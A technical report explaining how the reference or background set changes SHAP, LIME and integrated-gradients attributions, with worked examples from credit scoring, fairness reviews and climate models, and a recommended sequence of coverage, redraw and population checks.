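# How the choice of reference points changes local explanations, and how to check that an explanation survives it

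## What a local explanation compares a prediction with

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. Local explanations matter most where a prediction leads to a decision about a person. Hwang, Lee and colleagues point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) that organisations in lending, healthcare and public services use them to justify outcomes to the people concerned and to show that they comply with regulation. SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used tools for local explanation, both compare the case being explained with other points. Changing those points can change the size, order or even sign of the features' numbers.

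The model $f$ takes a row of feature values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a number. A lender's model, for example, might take an applicant's payment history, savings and loan size and return the probability of default. The *target point* is the single input whose prediction is being explained. An *attribution* is the number that the explainer, the program that produces the explanation, assigns to one feature for its part in that prediction. An attribution of +0.08 for loan size means that this applicant's loan size raised the predicted probability by 0.08. Every attribution is relative to a starting level, which comes from other points.

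### Why the explainer needs other points

The natural way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it and see how the prediction changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods based on this idea, including SHAP and LIME. But *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, notes that most models cannot handle arbitrary missing values. A model with ten features still needs ten values, so the method has to replace the value it removes with another one.

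One way to handle a missing feature is to train a separate model for every subset of the features. Some early methods did this, but ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the explanation then describes a family of models instead of the one that made the decision. Most of the other methods that Covert and colleagues list replace the missing value with a zero, a blurred patch of an image, a draw from the feature's whole range, or a value from real data. No substitute is completely neutral. Zero savings is a fact about an applicant, and the model has probably learned something about people with no savings, whereas a black image may pass for an absence of content. Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022) point out in *RbX* that outside settings such as images and text there may be no canonical baseline, and that attributions will depend on the one the user picks.

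According to its official documentation, SHAP simulates a missing feature by replacing its value with values from a background dataset that the user supplies. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a loan applicant has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To treat payment history as absent, SHAP keeps the low savings and the large loan, copies the payment history from a background row, and runs the model on the result. This is a *hybrid input*, an artificial case that takes some values from the target point and the rest from the background row.

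An explainer compares the target point with a set of points. We call this set the *reference set* for every method, though in SHAP it is known as the *background set*.

### From hybrid inputs to attributions

Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $S$ be a *coalition*, any subset whose values come from the target point. With background rows $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$, the coalition value is the average prediction over the hybrid inputs:

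$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\left(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\right)$$

When $S$ contains every feature, $v(N)$ is $f(x)$. When $S$ is empty, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction over the background rows. The attributions must add up to the difference between these two numbers.

The rule for sharing it out comes from Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are the features, and feature $i$ receives

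$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature $i$ switches from background values to the target's value after the features in $S$ have switched. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the fraction in front as the probability that exactly the features in $S$ switch before $i$ when features switch one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the change from switching feature $i$, averaged over all possible orders.

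In any one order, the changes run from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$ without a gap, so they add up to the whole difference. The average over orders inherits this, which gives the sum rule:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\left(z^{(k)}\right)$$

The background set therefore fixes the total that the features share, through the average background prediction, and affects how that total is divided among them, through the hybrid inputs.

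Shapley's uniqueness theorem, often cited in favour of SHAP, shows that for a given $v$, only one way of dividing the total satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a feature that never changes the payoff. The theorem does not determine which $v$ to use. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known features, then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical, which leads to the plain average above. Even exactly calculated SHAP values depend on the background data. R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, the manual page for an implementation in the R language, describes the values for up to eight features as "exact regarding the selected background data".

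### The smallest example

Take a model with two features that multiplies them, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The target point is $(2, 1)$, so the prediction is 2. The background set has a single row, $(0, 0)$. There are four coalitions:

| Features from the target | Input to the model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 |

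If $x_1$ switches first, the prediction stays at 0, and switching $x_2$ then raises it to 2. If $x_2$ switches first, the increase comes from switching $x_1$ instead. Averaging the two orders gives attributions of $(1, 1)$, which add up to $2 - 0 = 2$, as the sum rule requires.

The attributions are equal even though, at the target point, a small increase in $x_2$ raises the prediction twice as fast as the same increase in $x_1$. They divide up the change in the prediction over the whole move from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, and do not forecast the effect of a small change. Two of the four predictions used to calculate them come from the hybrid inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the two features always rise and fall together in real data, neither input could occur, and the division between the features would depend on the model's behaviour on inputs it was never trained on.

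Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that the attribution against a whole set of background rows is the average of the attributions against each row alone.

Other explainers use their points differently. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates artificial points around the target point and runs the model on them. LIME then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving nearby points more weight, and uses the coefficients as the attributions.

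Region-based methods such as RbX use their reference set, the *context points*, to find the region around a target point where predictions stay close to the target's. They then rank the features by how far each would have to move, alone, to leave that region. Lemhadri and colleagues present it as an advantage that RbX users specify a range of predictions instead of a baseline row. This is simpler, but the method still needs representative context points, so the user still has to choose a reference set.

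### Three ways for an explanation to be unstable

Researchers use "stability" and "robustness" to mean several different properties, and a good result on one is not evidence about the others. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) sort the tests by what the tester changes: the input, the model, or the explainer's settings. The reference set is one of these settings.

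Researchers have most often tested the stability of explanations by changing the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, looked for the largest change in an explanation, relative to the change in the input, within a small neighbourhood of a point. On a synthetic dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP explanations were steady for a linear classifier but differed considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score for how far attributions move on average when slight random noise is added to the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes "how similar the explanations are for similar instances" as an established definition of stability. A software package advertised as giving stable explanations may well have passed only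 tests that change the input.

Retraining the model can also change an explanation. Hwang and colleagues separated this effect from that of the background draw by varying one random seed for training and another for the explainer. On two small datasets, of 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations. On two large ones, of about 45,000 rows each, the explainer caused more. Their explainer seed did not control every random step inside SHAP, so the explainer's effect includes some randomness beyond the background draw. An explanation that changes after retraining can still be correct, since the new model may use the features differently.

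The rest of this report covers the remaining source of change, the reference set, with the input and the model held fixed. A linear model shows that an attribution can be stable under small changes to the input and still depend heavily on the reference set. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every thousand of income. Lundberg and Lee show that, for linear models, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the gap between the target's value and the background mean. If an applicant earns 50 thousand and the background set has a mean income of 40 thousand, income gets +20. Changing the applicant's income by a hundred changes the attribution by only 0.2. But if the background set is replaced with approved applicants whose mean income is 60 thousand, the attribution of income becomes −20.

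### Noise, or a different question

Both +20 and −20 are correct for their own comparisons, because the applicant earns more than applicants in general but less than those the bank approved. The group of cases that a reference set is meant to represent is the *reference population*, and changing it changes the question being asked. In Merrick and Taly's example, a program gives a student's work a B+. The useful question is why the work did not get an A−, so the reference population should be the work that did, rather than everything the class handed in. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in the product model, with $(1,1)$ as the target point. The attributions are $(½, ½)$ against $(0,0)$, but $(0, 1)$ against $(1,0)$, where the first feature already has its final value.

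Sampling noise also changes attributions, but its effect is different from that of changing the reference population. Suppose we draw a hundred people at random from the population of all applicants, whose mean income is 40 thousand. The sample mean might be 39 thousand, which gives income an attribution of +22, or 41.5 thousand, which gives +17. Both are imprecise estimates of the same value, the +20 that the full population gives. Larger samples bring such estimates closer together, but no sample size will reconcile +20 with −20, because those attributions compare the applicant with different populations.

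On real data the noise can be large. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. With 100 randomly chosen reference rows, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as reference, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. The first attribution was probably negative only because of which rows happened to be drawn.

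Hwang and colleagues put the distinction in statistical terms: the background distribution is part of the quantity that SHAP estimates, so changing the distribution changes that quantity. *RelShap* (2026) holds that the choice of reference data has negligible impact as long as the distributions stay aligned, and that problems start when the reference distribution shifts away from the training data. This seems right for two large sets from one population, but the bicycle example shows that it does not extend to samples of a hundred rows. A deliberate shift also need not be a problem. For example, a rejected applicant who wants to know how she differs from approved ones needs a shifted reference set.

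The two sources of change need separate checks, done in order. The first step is to choose the reference population, because that choice determines what the numbers mean. Merrick and Taly likewise put "formulate" before "approximate" and "explain". The second step is to set up the explainer with a reference set that represents that population. The third is to check *coverage*, which is how well the reference set represents the feature values, and combinations of values, that can plausibly occur. This check comes before any repetition because repeated samples from a source with a gap will all have the same gap, and may still agree closely with one another.

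Next, the *redraw check* repeats the explanation with new samples from the same population to measure the noise. The *population check* then repeats it with other defensible populations. This check has to come second because a difference between populations means little until one knows how much two samples from the same population differ. Finally, the report should include the population and the results of both checks next to the attributions.

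## Choosing the comparison group that fits the question

When people explain an event to each other, they usually say why it happened rather than something else. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses this finding to interpret Shapley values, citing Tim Miller's survey of social science research on explanation, which traces it to the philosopher Peter Lipton. In a SHAP explanation, the event is the prediction for the target point, and the background set supplies the alternative. Whoever produces the explanation should therefore be able to complete the question "Why did the model predict this rather than ...?" before choosing any background rows.

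### One case, several comparison groups

In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained one borrower's prediction three times, changing only the reference population. Their model used ten financial variables to predict the probability that a borrower would fall behind on a loan. This borrower had defaulted, but the model's prediction was close to the median, so the model had failed to flag the case.

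Monthly income had the largest attribution when the borrower was compared with all applicants or with those who had repaid. Compared with defaulters, income mattered less, and two other features ranked above it: the number of times the borrower had been 90 days late with a payment, and revolving utilisation, the share of available credit that the borrower was using. Revolving utilisation raised the prediction relative to all applicants and to those who had repaid, but lowered it relative to defaulters, presumably because this borrower was using more of the available credit than most applicants but less than most defaulters.

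The explanations against all applicants and against payers looked alike because most applicants are payers. Woźnica and colleagues argue that the bank should compare this borrower with defaulters, because it wants to know why the model did not give him the high risk that it gives to others who default. A borrower who asks why he looks riskier than people who repaid needs a comparison with payers instead.

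Their other case is a model that predicts footballers' market value from their skill ratings. The target is Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper with a reflexes rating of 82. When he is compared with all players, his reflexes have the largest attribution, which is positive. The attribution is smaller but still positive when he is compared with all goalkeepers, and negative when he is compared with the most valuable goalkeepers.

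Woźnica and colleagues report no redraws, so noise could account for part of the smaller shifts in both cases. But the reversal for reflexes occurs because a rating of 82 is high for a goalkeeper and low for one of the best. If Lodygin wants to know how to raise his value, comparing him with the best goalkeepers is more useful than comparing him with all players, which mainly shows that he is a goalkeeper.

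### Comparing with everyone

*Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection* (Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes random rows from the training data as the usual background set. One advantage is that the starting level is the average prediction, which is easy to understand. Another is that every target point gets the same reference, so the explanations of two applicants start from the same level.

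But "everyone" depends on who is in the data. Woźnica and colleagues give an example where a credit score equals 5/3 of a person's wages plus 2/3 of their savings. Defaulters earn 25 on average and payers earn 75 (assuming the printed pairs of numbers list wages first, which fits the results they describe). An applicant earns 40. Because the score is linear, the attribution to wages is 5/3 times the difference between 40 and the average wage in the reference set. If payers make up a share $p$ of that set, the average wage is $25 + 50p$, and the attribution is zero at $p = 0.3$. It is +8.3 with 20% payers and −16.7 with 50%. The analyst could accurately label either reference set "all customers", so the label should be more specific, such as "all applicants in a given year" or "all borrowers with a finished loan", which excludes everyone the lender turned down.

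Comparing with everyone also gives small attributions to features whose values are common. Merrick and Taly give the example of a moving company that uses a model to recommend applicants for hiring. Men make up 90% of the applicants, and half of all applicants are good lifters, all of them men. Suppose the model recommends every man and no woman. For a man who is a good lifter, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.9, so the attributions add up to only 0.1, all of which goes to being male.

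This number is correct, but someone reviewing the model for discrimination could easily misread it, because sex alone decides the outcome. When the comparison group is female applicants, whose predictions are all 0, being male gets an attribution of 1.0.

A variant of the model recommends only men who are also good lifters. It treats the two features identically, but when the comparison group is all applicants, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, because most applicants are already male. Merrick and Taly show that both features get 0.375 if the reference set contains every combination of values in equal numbers. They do not recommend such a set for real data, because it can give so much weight to extreme and irrelevant cases that it hides how the model treats ordinary ones.

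### Comparing with a contrast group

Merrick and Taly instead recommend a contrast group of the cases that the questioner has in mind as the alternative, such as the A− work in their grading example. The analyst can define this group by an outcome (people who repaid), a feature (goalkeepers), or both (the most valuable goalkeepers). For a fairness review, Vellaichamy and colleagues use the group that may have an advantage as the background set, so they explain predictions for women by comparing them with those for men.

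Vellaichamy and colleagues also give an example in which changing the background set appears to reverse the ranking of two features across a whole dataset, but it is weaker evidence than the loan and goalkeeper cases. With all rows as the background, the features score 0 and about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. Both scores are zero up to rounding error, so that background gives no ranking to reverse. Positive and negative attributions probably cancelled out in the averaging.

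An analyst who defines the comparison group by outcome must also choose between the actual outcome and the model's prediction. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, distinguish between rows with a different label and rows with a different prediction. In lending, people who repaid and people the model would approve are different groups. A rejected applicant who wants to know how the model distinguished her from successful applicants should be compared with people the model would approve. A bank investigating a default that its model missed should compare the borrower with actual defaulters, as in the loan case.

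A contrast group's main weakness is that its members may have little in common with the target. Albini and colleagues describe a customer with a new account and no mortgage. Comparing her with average customers, many of them homeowners with old accounts, may not help her much, even if the comparison correctly identifies the differences.

### Comparing with similar cases that got the other decision

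Albini and colleagues therefore use counterfactual points as the background set, meaning plausible inputs close to the target for which the model makes a different decision. For each rejected applicant, they searched the training data for the 100 most similar rows that the model would accept, measuring similarity by how far apart two people's percentile ranks are on each feature. The explanation then addresses why the model rejected this person when it accepts people much like her.

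In an example with two features, one feature appears to protect the applicant from rejection when the applicant is compared with the whole training set, but both features count towards the rejection when the comparison is with similar applicants who were accepted.

An attribution still does not show the applicant whether to raise or lower a feature. If her number of credit accounts counts against her, for example, she could have too many or too few. Albini and colleagues give each feature a direction, which is up if the feature's average among the counterfactual points is higher than her value and down if it is lower.

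Albini and colleagues tested the method by simulating people who acted on the explanations they received. Each simulated person changed only the few features that counted most towards the rejection, in the suggested directions, until the decision flipped. The researchers ran this for up to 4,000 rejected cases on each of three datasets, two about loans and one about wine, and measured the total distance moved in percentiles. On all three, the counterfactual background led to a shorter distance more often than not, whether the alternative was the whole training set, the rows with a different label or the rows with a different prediction.

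This is good evidence that the choice of reference matters for advice, but it probably overstates the benefit. The counterfactual explanations came with directions worked out for each person, while the alternatives used one direction per feature for everybody, based on correlations in the training data. Part of the gain may come from the individual directions rather than the choice of reference. The simulation also assumes that people can change each feature separately, which real applicants may not be able to do.

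Attributions are also harder to compare across applicants when each has her own reference set, because +0.1 for one person and +0.1 for another start from different levels. An applicant with an unusual profile may have no similar accepted applicants, and the 100 nearest rows are then a distant contrast group. The analyst should check the distances before describing the reference as "people like you".

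### Comparing with cases that got an average prediction

Suppose the question really is why a prediction differs from the average. A tempting shortcut is to use one artificial row that contains the average value of every feature. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a working paper from July 2026, shows why this fails for a model that is not linear. His example is

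$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average input is $(0, 0)$, and its prediction is 1. The average prediction is 2, because $(x_1-1)^2$ averages 2 and $x_2$ averages 0. An explanation against the average input therefore divides up $f(x) - 1$, when the question was about $f(x) - 2$. Collecting more data does not close this gap.

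Hentschel proposes using real rows whose predictions are close to the average. The analyst computes the model's prediction for every row of the training data and takes a fixed number of rows, say 100, with predictions closest to the average. The analyst then slides this window slightly up or down until the mean prediction of the selected rows matches the overall average as closely as possible, and reports any remaining gap.

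Because the model adds one term for each feature, the attributions have a simple form:

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 - \overline{(x_1-1)^2}, \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - \overline{x_2},$$

where the bars are averages over the reference set. Hentschel computed them for a million target points and five reference sets:

| Reference set | Rows | Mean prediction of the reference set | Average attribution of $x_1$ | Average attribution of $x_2$ |
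|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One artificial point with prediction 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| Random sample | 100 | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Simulated rows with predictions near 2 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| Real rows with predictions near 2 | 101 | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The targets in this run have an average prediction of about 2.06, so against a reference level of 2 the two attributions should add up to about 0.06. With the average input as the reference, they add up to 1.06. The single artificial point gives the right total, but it lies in a region with little data, and its high value of $x_2$ (about 1.6) produces two large attributions that nearly cancel. The real rows give almost the same result as rows simulated from the true feature distribution, which is reassuring because that distribution is unknown in practice.

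These are averages over many targets, and a local explanation concerns only one. Take the target point $(0, 0.3)$, which has a prediction of 1.3. Hentschel's figures imply that among the real rows with predictions near 2, $(x_1-1)^2$ averages about 1.44 and $x_2$ about 0.56. The attributions for this target are then:

| Reference | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
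| Average input | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Whole population | −1.00 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Real rows with predictions near 2 | −0.44 | −0.26 | −0.70 |

The prediction is high relative to the average input but low relative to the other two references. Those two give the same total but opposite signs for $x_2$'s contribution. The target's $x_2$ value of 0.3 is above the population average of 0 but below the average among rows with predictions near 2. That average is higher because most rows have $x_1$ near 0, which contributes only 1, so they need a high $x_2$ to reach 2.

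Hentschel argues for the rows near 2 because each is a typical outcome in itself, whereas the whole population reaches its average by mixing very high and very low predictions. His choice also avoids random draws, and random sets of 100 images shifted a digit classifier's attributions by about a tenth of their typical size. These are fair points, but this person's $x_2$ gets a negative attribution even though it is above average and a higher $x_2$ always raises the prediction in this model. The attribution is correct relative to people whose prediction was 2, but a reader who expects a comparison with people in general would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is unusually low.

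If a model's predictions cluster near 0 and 1, very few rows may have predictions near the average. Hentschel's remedy is to widen the window and report the gap. The reference set also depends on the model, so retraining changes it. Hentschel acknowledges that using real rows does not make the hybrid inputs realistic.

### Whether one reference can be canonical

Hentschel calls his reference set canonical for only one question, why a prediction differs from the model's average, although his paper's title suggests a general answer. To explain why the model classified a case as positive rather than negative, his appendix replaces the average with the decision threshold and uses rows close to it. With more than two classes, there are many such questions. Explaining why a model read a handwritten digit as a 5 rather than a 9 takes different reference rows from explaining why it read a 5 rather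 than a 4.

Woźnica and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a useful explanation always needs a broader context, which no method can supply automatically, and that an auditor should specify exactly which data an explanation must use. They also advise auditors to check the model's behaviour on more than one dataset.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A fixed rule for a fixed question is valuable because it makes it harder for an analyst to try several reference sets and keep the most flattering one. But the rule doesn't determine which question to ask, and in the example above, even "why not the average?" has two defensible references that give attributions with different signs. A sensible practice is to choose one reference for each question, write it down before computing any attributions, and show several explanations only when the recipients have several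 questions, as the bank and the borrower do in the loan case. A rejected applicant who receives five charts with conflicting signs and no guide to them is probably worse off than one who receives a single chart.

US credit rules leave a similar choice open. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning down an application, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes how a lender with a scoring system can select them. As of November 2025, the commentary named two acceptable methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

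For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, both methods are the same calculation as SHAP with different background sets, since a factor's attribution is the applicant's points minus the group's average points. Two lenders with the same scorecard could still give an applicant different main reasons, each using a method that the commentary names. Suppose the applicant has 30 points for income and 20 for credit history. If all applicants average 25 for income and 28 for credit history, credit history is the only shortfall. If those who just passed average 45 and 30, income is the larger shortfall.

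The commentary does not list comparison with all approved applicants among its methods, and many of those applicants may be far above the passing score. A lender that uses this group as its background set would apparently have to show that the resulting reasons are similar to those from one of the listed methods. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, which is another argument against sending several explanations at once.

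### Single baselines in integrated gradients

Some methods compare the target with one point instead of a set. The best known is integrated gradients, which is common for neural networks and needs a model with gradients, meaning slopes that a computer can calculate. The user picks a baseline $x'$, and the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

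The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the target $x$, averages the slope of the prediction with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the product model $x_1x_2$ with target $(2,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are $(1,1)$, the same as SHAP gives. The two methods can differ for other models in which features interact.

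For images, a common baseline is an all-black picture. If a pixel is also black in the target, then $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero, so the pixel gets zero attribution however the model uses it. A classifier might recognise crows by their black feathers, yet those feathers would get zero attribution. A black image also isn't necessarily neutral for the model. In Hentschel's digit classifier, the output for a black image was 2.13 units from the average output on a standardised scale, compared with 0.27 for a random set of 100 images.

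Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) had similar difficulties in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* with microscope slides of tissue, where their model represents each small patch as a list of numerical features. In such a representation, a baseline of zeros can carry an unintended meaning, and the dataset average leans towards the most common class. For slides with tumours, they used patches from slides without tumours as the baseline, in effect a contrast group.

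Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, examined baselines in a setting where the true equations are known. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. With the system's mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP gave similar results, and both ranked $y$ as the most important input. A simpler method, which multiplies each input by its slope, has a built-in baseline of zero. In the system's original units, its attributions therefore describe a departure from a state that the system never visits in its long-run behaviour. Higgs and colleagues warn that a mean state may be unrealistic too.

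They also describe a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues that is similar to the goalkeeper case. A network predicted the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. Against a baseline of 0°C, the tropics and subtropics had the largest attributions, which reflects why the Earth is warm at all. Against the 1850–1880 average, land and mid-latitude oceans stood out, showing which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period. Against 2025, which was 0.3°C warmer than 2022 in the data, all the attributions were small.

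### Why a faithfulness score cannot pick the baseline

Faithfulness scores measure how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, but they can't independently decide between attributions computed with different baselines, because the scores depend on a baseline too. Deletion, a common score, replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and records how quickly the prediction falls. Insertion starts from an image with nothing in it and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. In both tests, the values used in place of the missing pixels are another baseline that the tester has to choose.

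In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, filling the deleted pixels with zeros, averages, noise and several other replacements. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on which replacement they used.

Even for linear models, the explanation method that gets the best deletion score provably depends on how the tester changes the features. If the tester replaces features with zero, the best possible scores go to methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If the tester adds random noise instead, they go to methods that use the slope alone. Suppose a model has weights 3 and 1, and the target's values are 1 and 5. Setting each feature to zero changes the prediction by 3 and 5, so the second feature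 appears more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the prediction in the ratio 3 to 1, so the first appears more important. A score that deletes with zeros will therefore tend to favour explanations that also compare with zero, so using it to choose a baseline is circular.

Insertion gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. The rankings may agree because they mostly reflect how the model reacts to such images. To address this, Picard's team generates an image that produces no activity in the model's second-to-last layer. This removes information with less distortion than the standard replacements, which is useful for comparing methods on images, but it doesn't help an analyst decide whether to compare a borrower with payers or defaulters.

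The Lorenz-63 experiment suggests that knowing the true equations would not be enough to choose a baseline. Higgs and colleagues calculated the correct attributions from the physics, but they needed separate calculations for methods with a built-in baseline and methods with a chosen one. Excluding one outlying variant, the sizes of the network's attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the correct attributions for the same kind of method, and only 0.19 to 0.33 with those for the other kind. The two kinds of method also use different formulas, so the baseline is not the only cause of this gap.

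A score can help an analyst choose a reference set when it measures how well the explanation serves its purpose. If the purpose is to help rejected applicants, the analyst can compare reference sets by how much effort applicants need to get approved, as Albini and colleagues did in simulation. The result is a reason to prefer one reference set for giving advice, but not for reviewing fairness.

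## How the background set changes SHAP values

SHAP averages predictions over the background rows within each coalition, then combines the coalitions. Reversing these two steps shows exactly what each background row contributes. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) used this rearrangement to correct an early version of SHAP for neural networks, which had compared every case with a single row of average feature values.

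### One explanation for each background row

Suppose the background set has only one row, $z$. Every coalition value is then a single prediction, and the Shapley formula gives the *per-row attribution*

$$\phi_i(x; z) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S \left[ f\left(x_{S\cup\{i\}},\, z_{N\setminus (S\cup\{i\})}\right) - f\left(x_S,\, z_{N\setminus S}\right) \right],$$

where $w_S$ stands for the fraction $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$. With $K$ rows, each coalition value is an average of $K$ predictions, so the change in the brackets is an average of $K$ changes. The fraction $w_S$ is the same for every row, which means that the two sums can trade places:

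$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w_S\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} [\,\cdots]_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{S} w_S\,[\,\cdots]_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i\left(x; z^{(k)}\right).$$

The SHAP value is therefore the average of the per-row attributions, as Merrick and Taly also proved. If the rows have unequal weights $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to 1, the same steps give $\phi_i = \sum_k p_k\, \phi_i(x; z^{(k)})$, so the attribution is linear in the weights.

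This is why being male received 0.1 in the moving-company example. Being male gets 1.0 when the reference is a woman and 0 when it is a man, and women make up 10% of the applicants.

Linearity also limits how much a change of background can change an attribution. The attribution always lies between the smallest and largest per-row attributions, and replacing one row out of a hundred moves it by a hundredth of the difference between the old and new rows' attributions. An analyst who saves the per-row attributions can compute the explanation for any mixture of those rows without rerunning the model, or search for the mixture that changes the explanation most.

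SHAP values are linear in the weights on the background rows but usually not in the feature values in those rows. Explaining a case against the average row therefore usually gives a different result from explaining it against each row and averaging the explanations, which is why the early version of SHAP for neural networks needed correcting.

### What one row does in the product model

Return to the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ with target point $(2,1)$, and compare it with a single row $(z_1, z_2)$. The four predictions are $z_1z_2$ with no features from the target, $2z_2$ with only $x_1$ from the target, $z_1$ with only $x_2$, and 2 with both. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

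$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[(2z_2 - z_1z_2) + (2 - z_1)\right] = \tfrac12(2-z_1)(1+z_2),$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[(z_1 - z_1z_2) + (2 - 2z_2)\right] = \tfrac12(1-z_2)(2+z_1).$$

Each feature's attribution is the target's value minus the row's value, multiplied by the average of the target's and the row's values for the other feature. The row's value for one feature therefore affects the other feature's attribution.

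| Background | Average prediction | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row (0, 3) | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Both rows, equally weighted | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With $(0,3)$ as the reference point, the second feature changes from 3 to 1. If it changes first, the prediction stays the same, because $x_1$ is still 0. If it changes second, the prediction drops from 6 to 2. Its SHAP value is the average of 0 and −4, which is −2.

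If the row $(0,3)$ has weight $p$ and $(0,0)$ has the rest, the attribution of $x_2$ is $1-3p$, which changes sign when $p$ passes one third. The average background prediction, which the shap library reports as `expected_value`, is 0 for every $p$. An analyst who compares only this number between two background sets would miss the change.

A single extreme row can have the same effect. With a background of 99 copies of $(0,0)$ and one row $(0,300)$, the attributions are $(4,-2)$. Without the extreme row, they would be $(1,1)$. The model predicts 0 for every background row, including the extreme one.

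The factor $(2-z_1)$ is zero when a background row has the same value of $x_1$ as the target, so that row contributes nothing to the attribution of $x_1$. In every model, only background rows that differ from the target on a feature contribute to that feature's attribution, because replacing a value with itself doesn't change the model's output.

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on health survey data to predict whether people would die within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex accounted for much of his high predicted risk when the background set was the general population, but neither was important when it was men over 60. His sex must then get an attribution of exactly zero, since every background row is also male, but his age can still get a small one.

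Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest using this property deliberately. If the reference has the same age as a rejected loan applicant, age gets no attribution, and the explanation can be limited to things the applicant can change. But it then no longer shows whether age affected the decision, so it would be a poor choice for a fairness review.

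### Models without interactions

A model is *additive* if each feature makes its own separate contribution to the prediction:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x_i).$$

Linear models are the simplest case, but each $f_i$ can be any curve. Switching feature $i$ from the row's value to the target's value then changes the prediction by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(z_i)$, whatever the other features are. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prove that this difference is the only attribution against a single row that meets the usual fairness conditions. Averaging over the background gives

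$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_i\left(z_i^{(k)}\right).$$

For an additive model with ten features, SHAP values depend on the background set only through ten averages, one per feature. Shuffling the values within each column of the background set would therefore leave the explanation unchanged.

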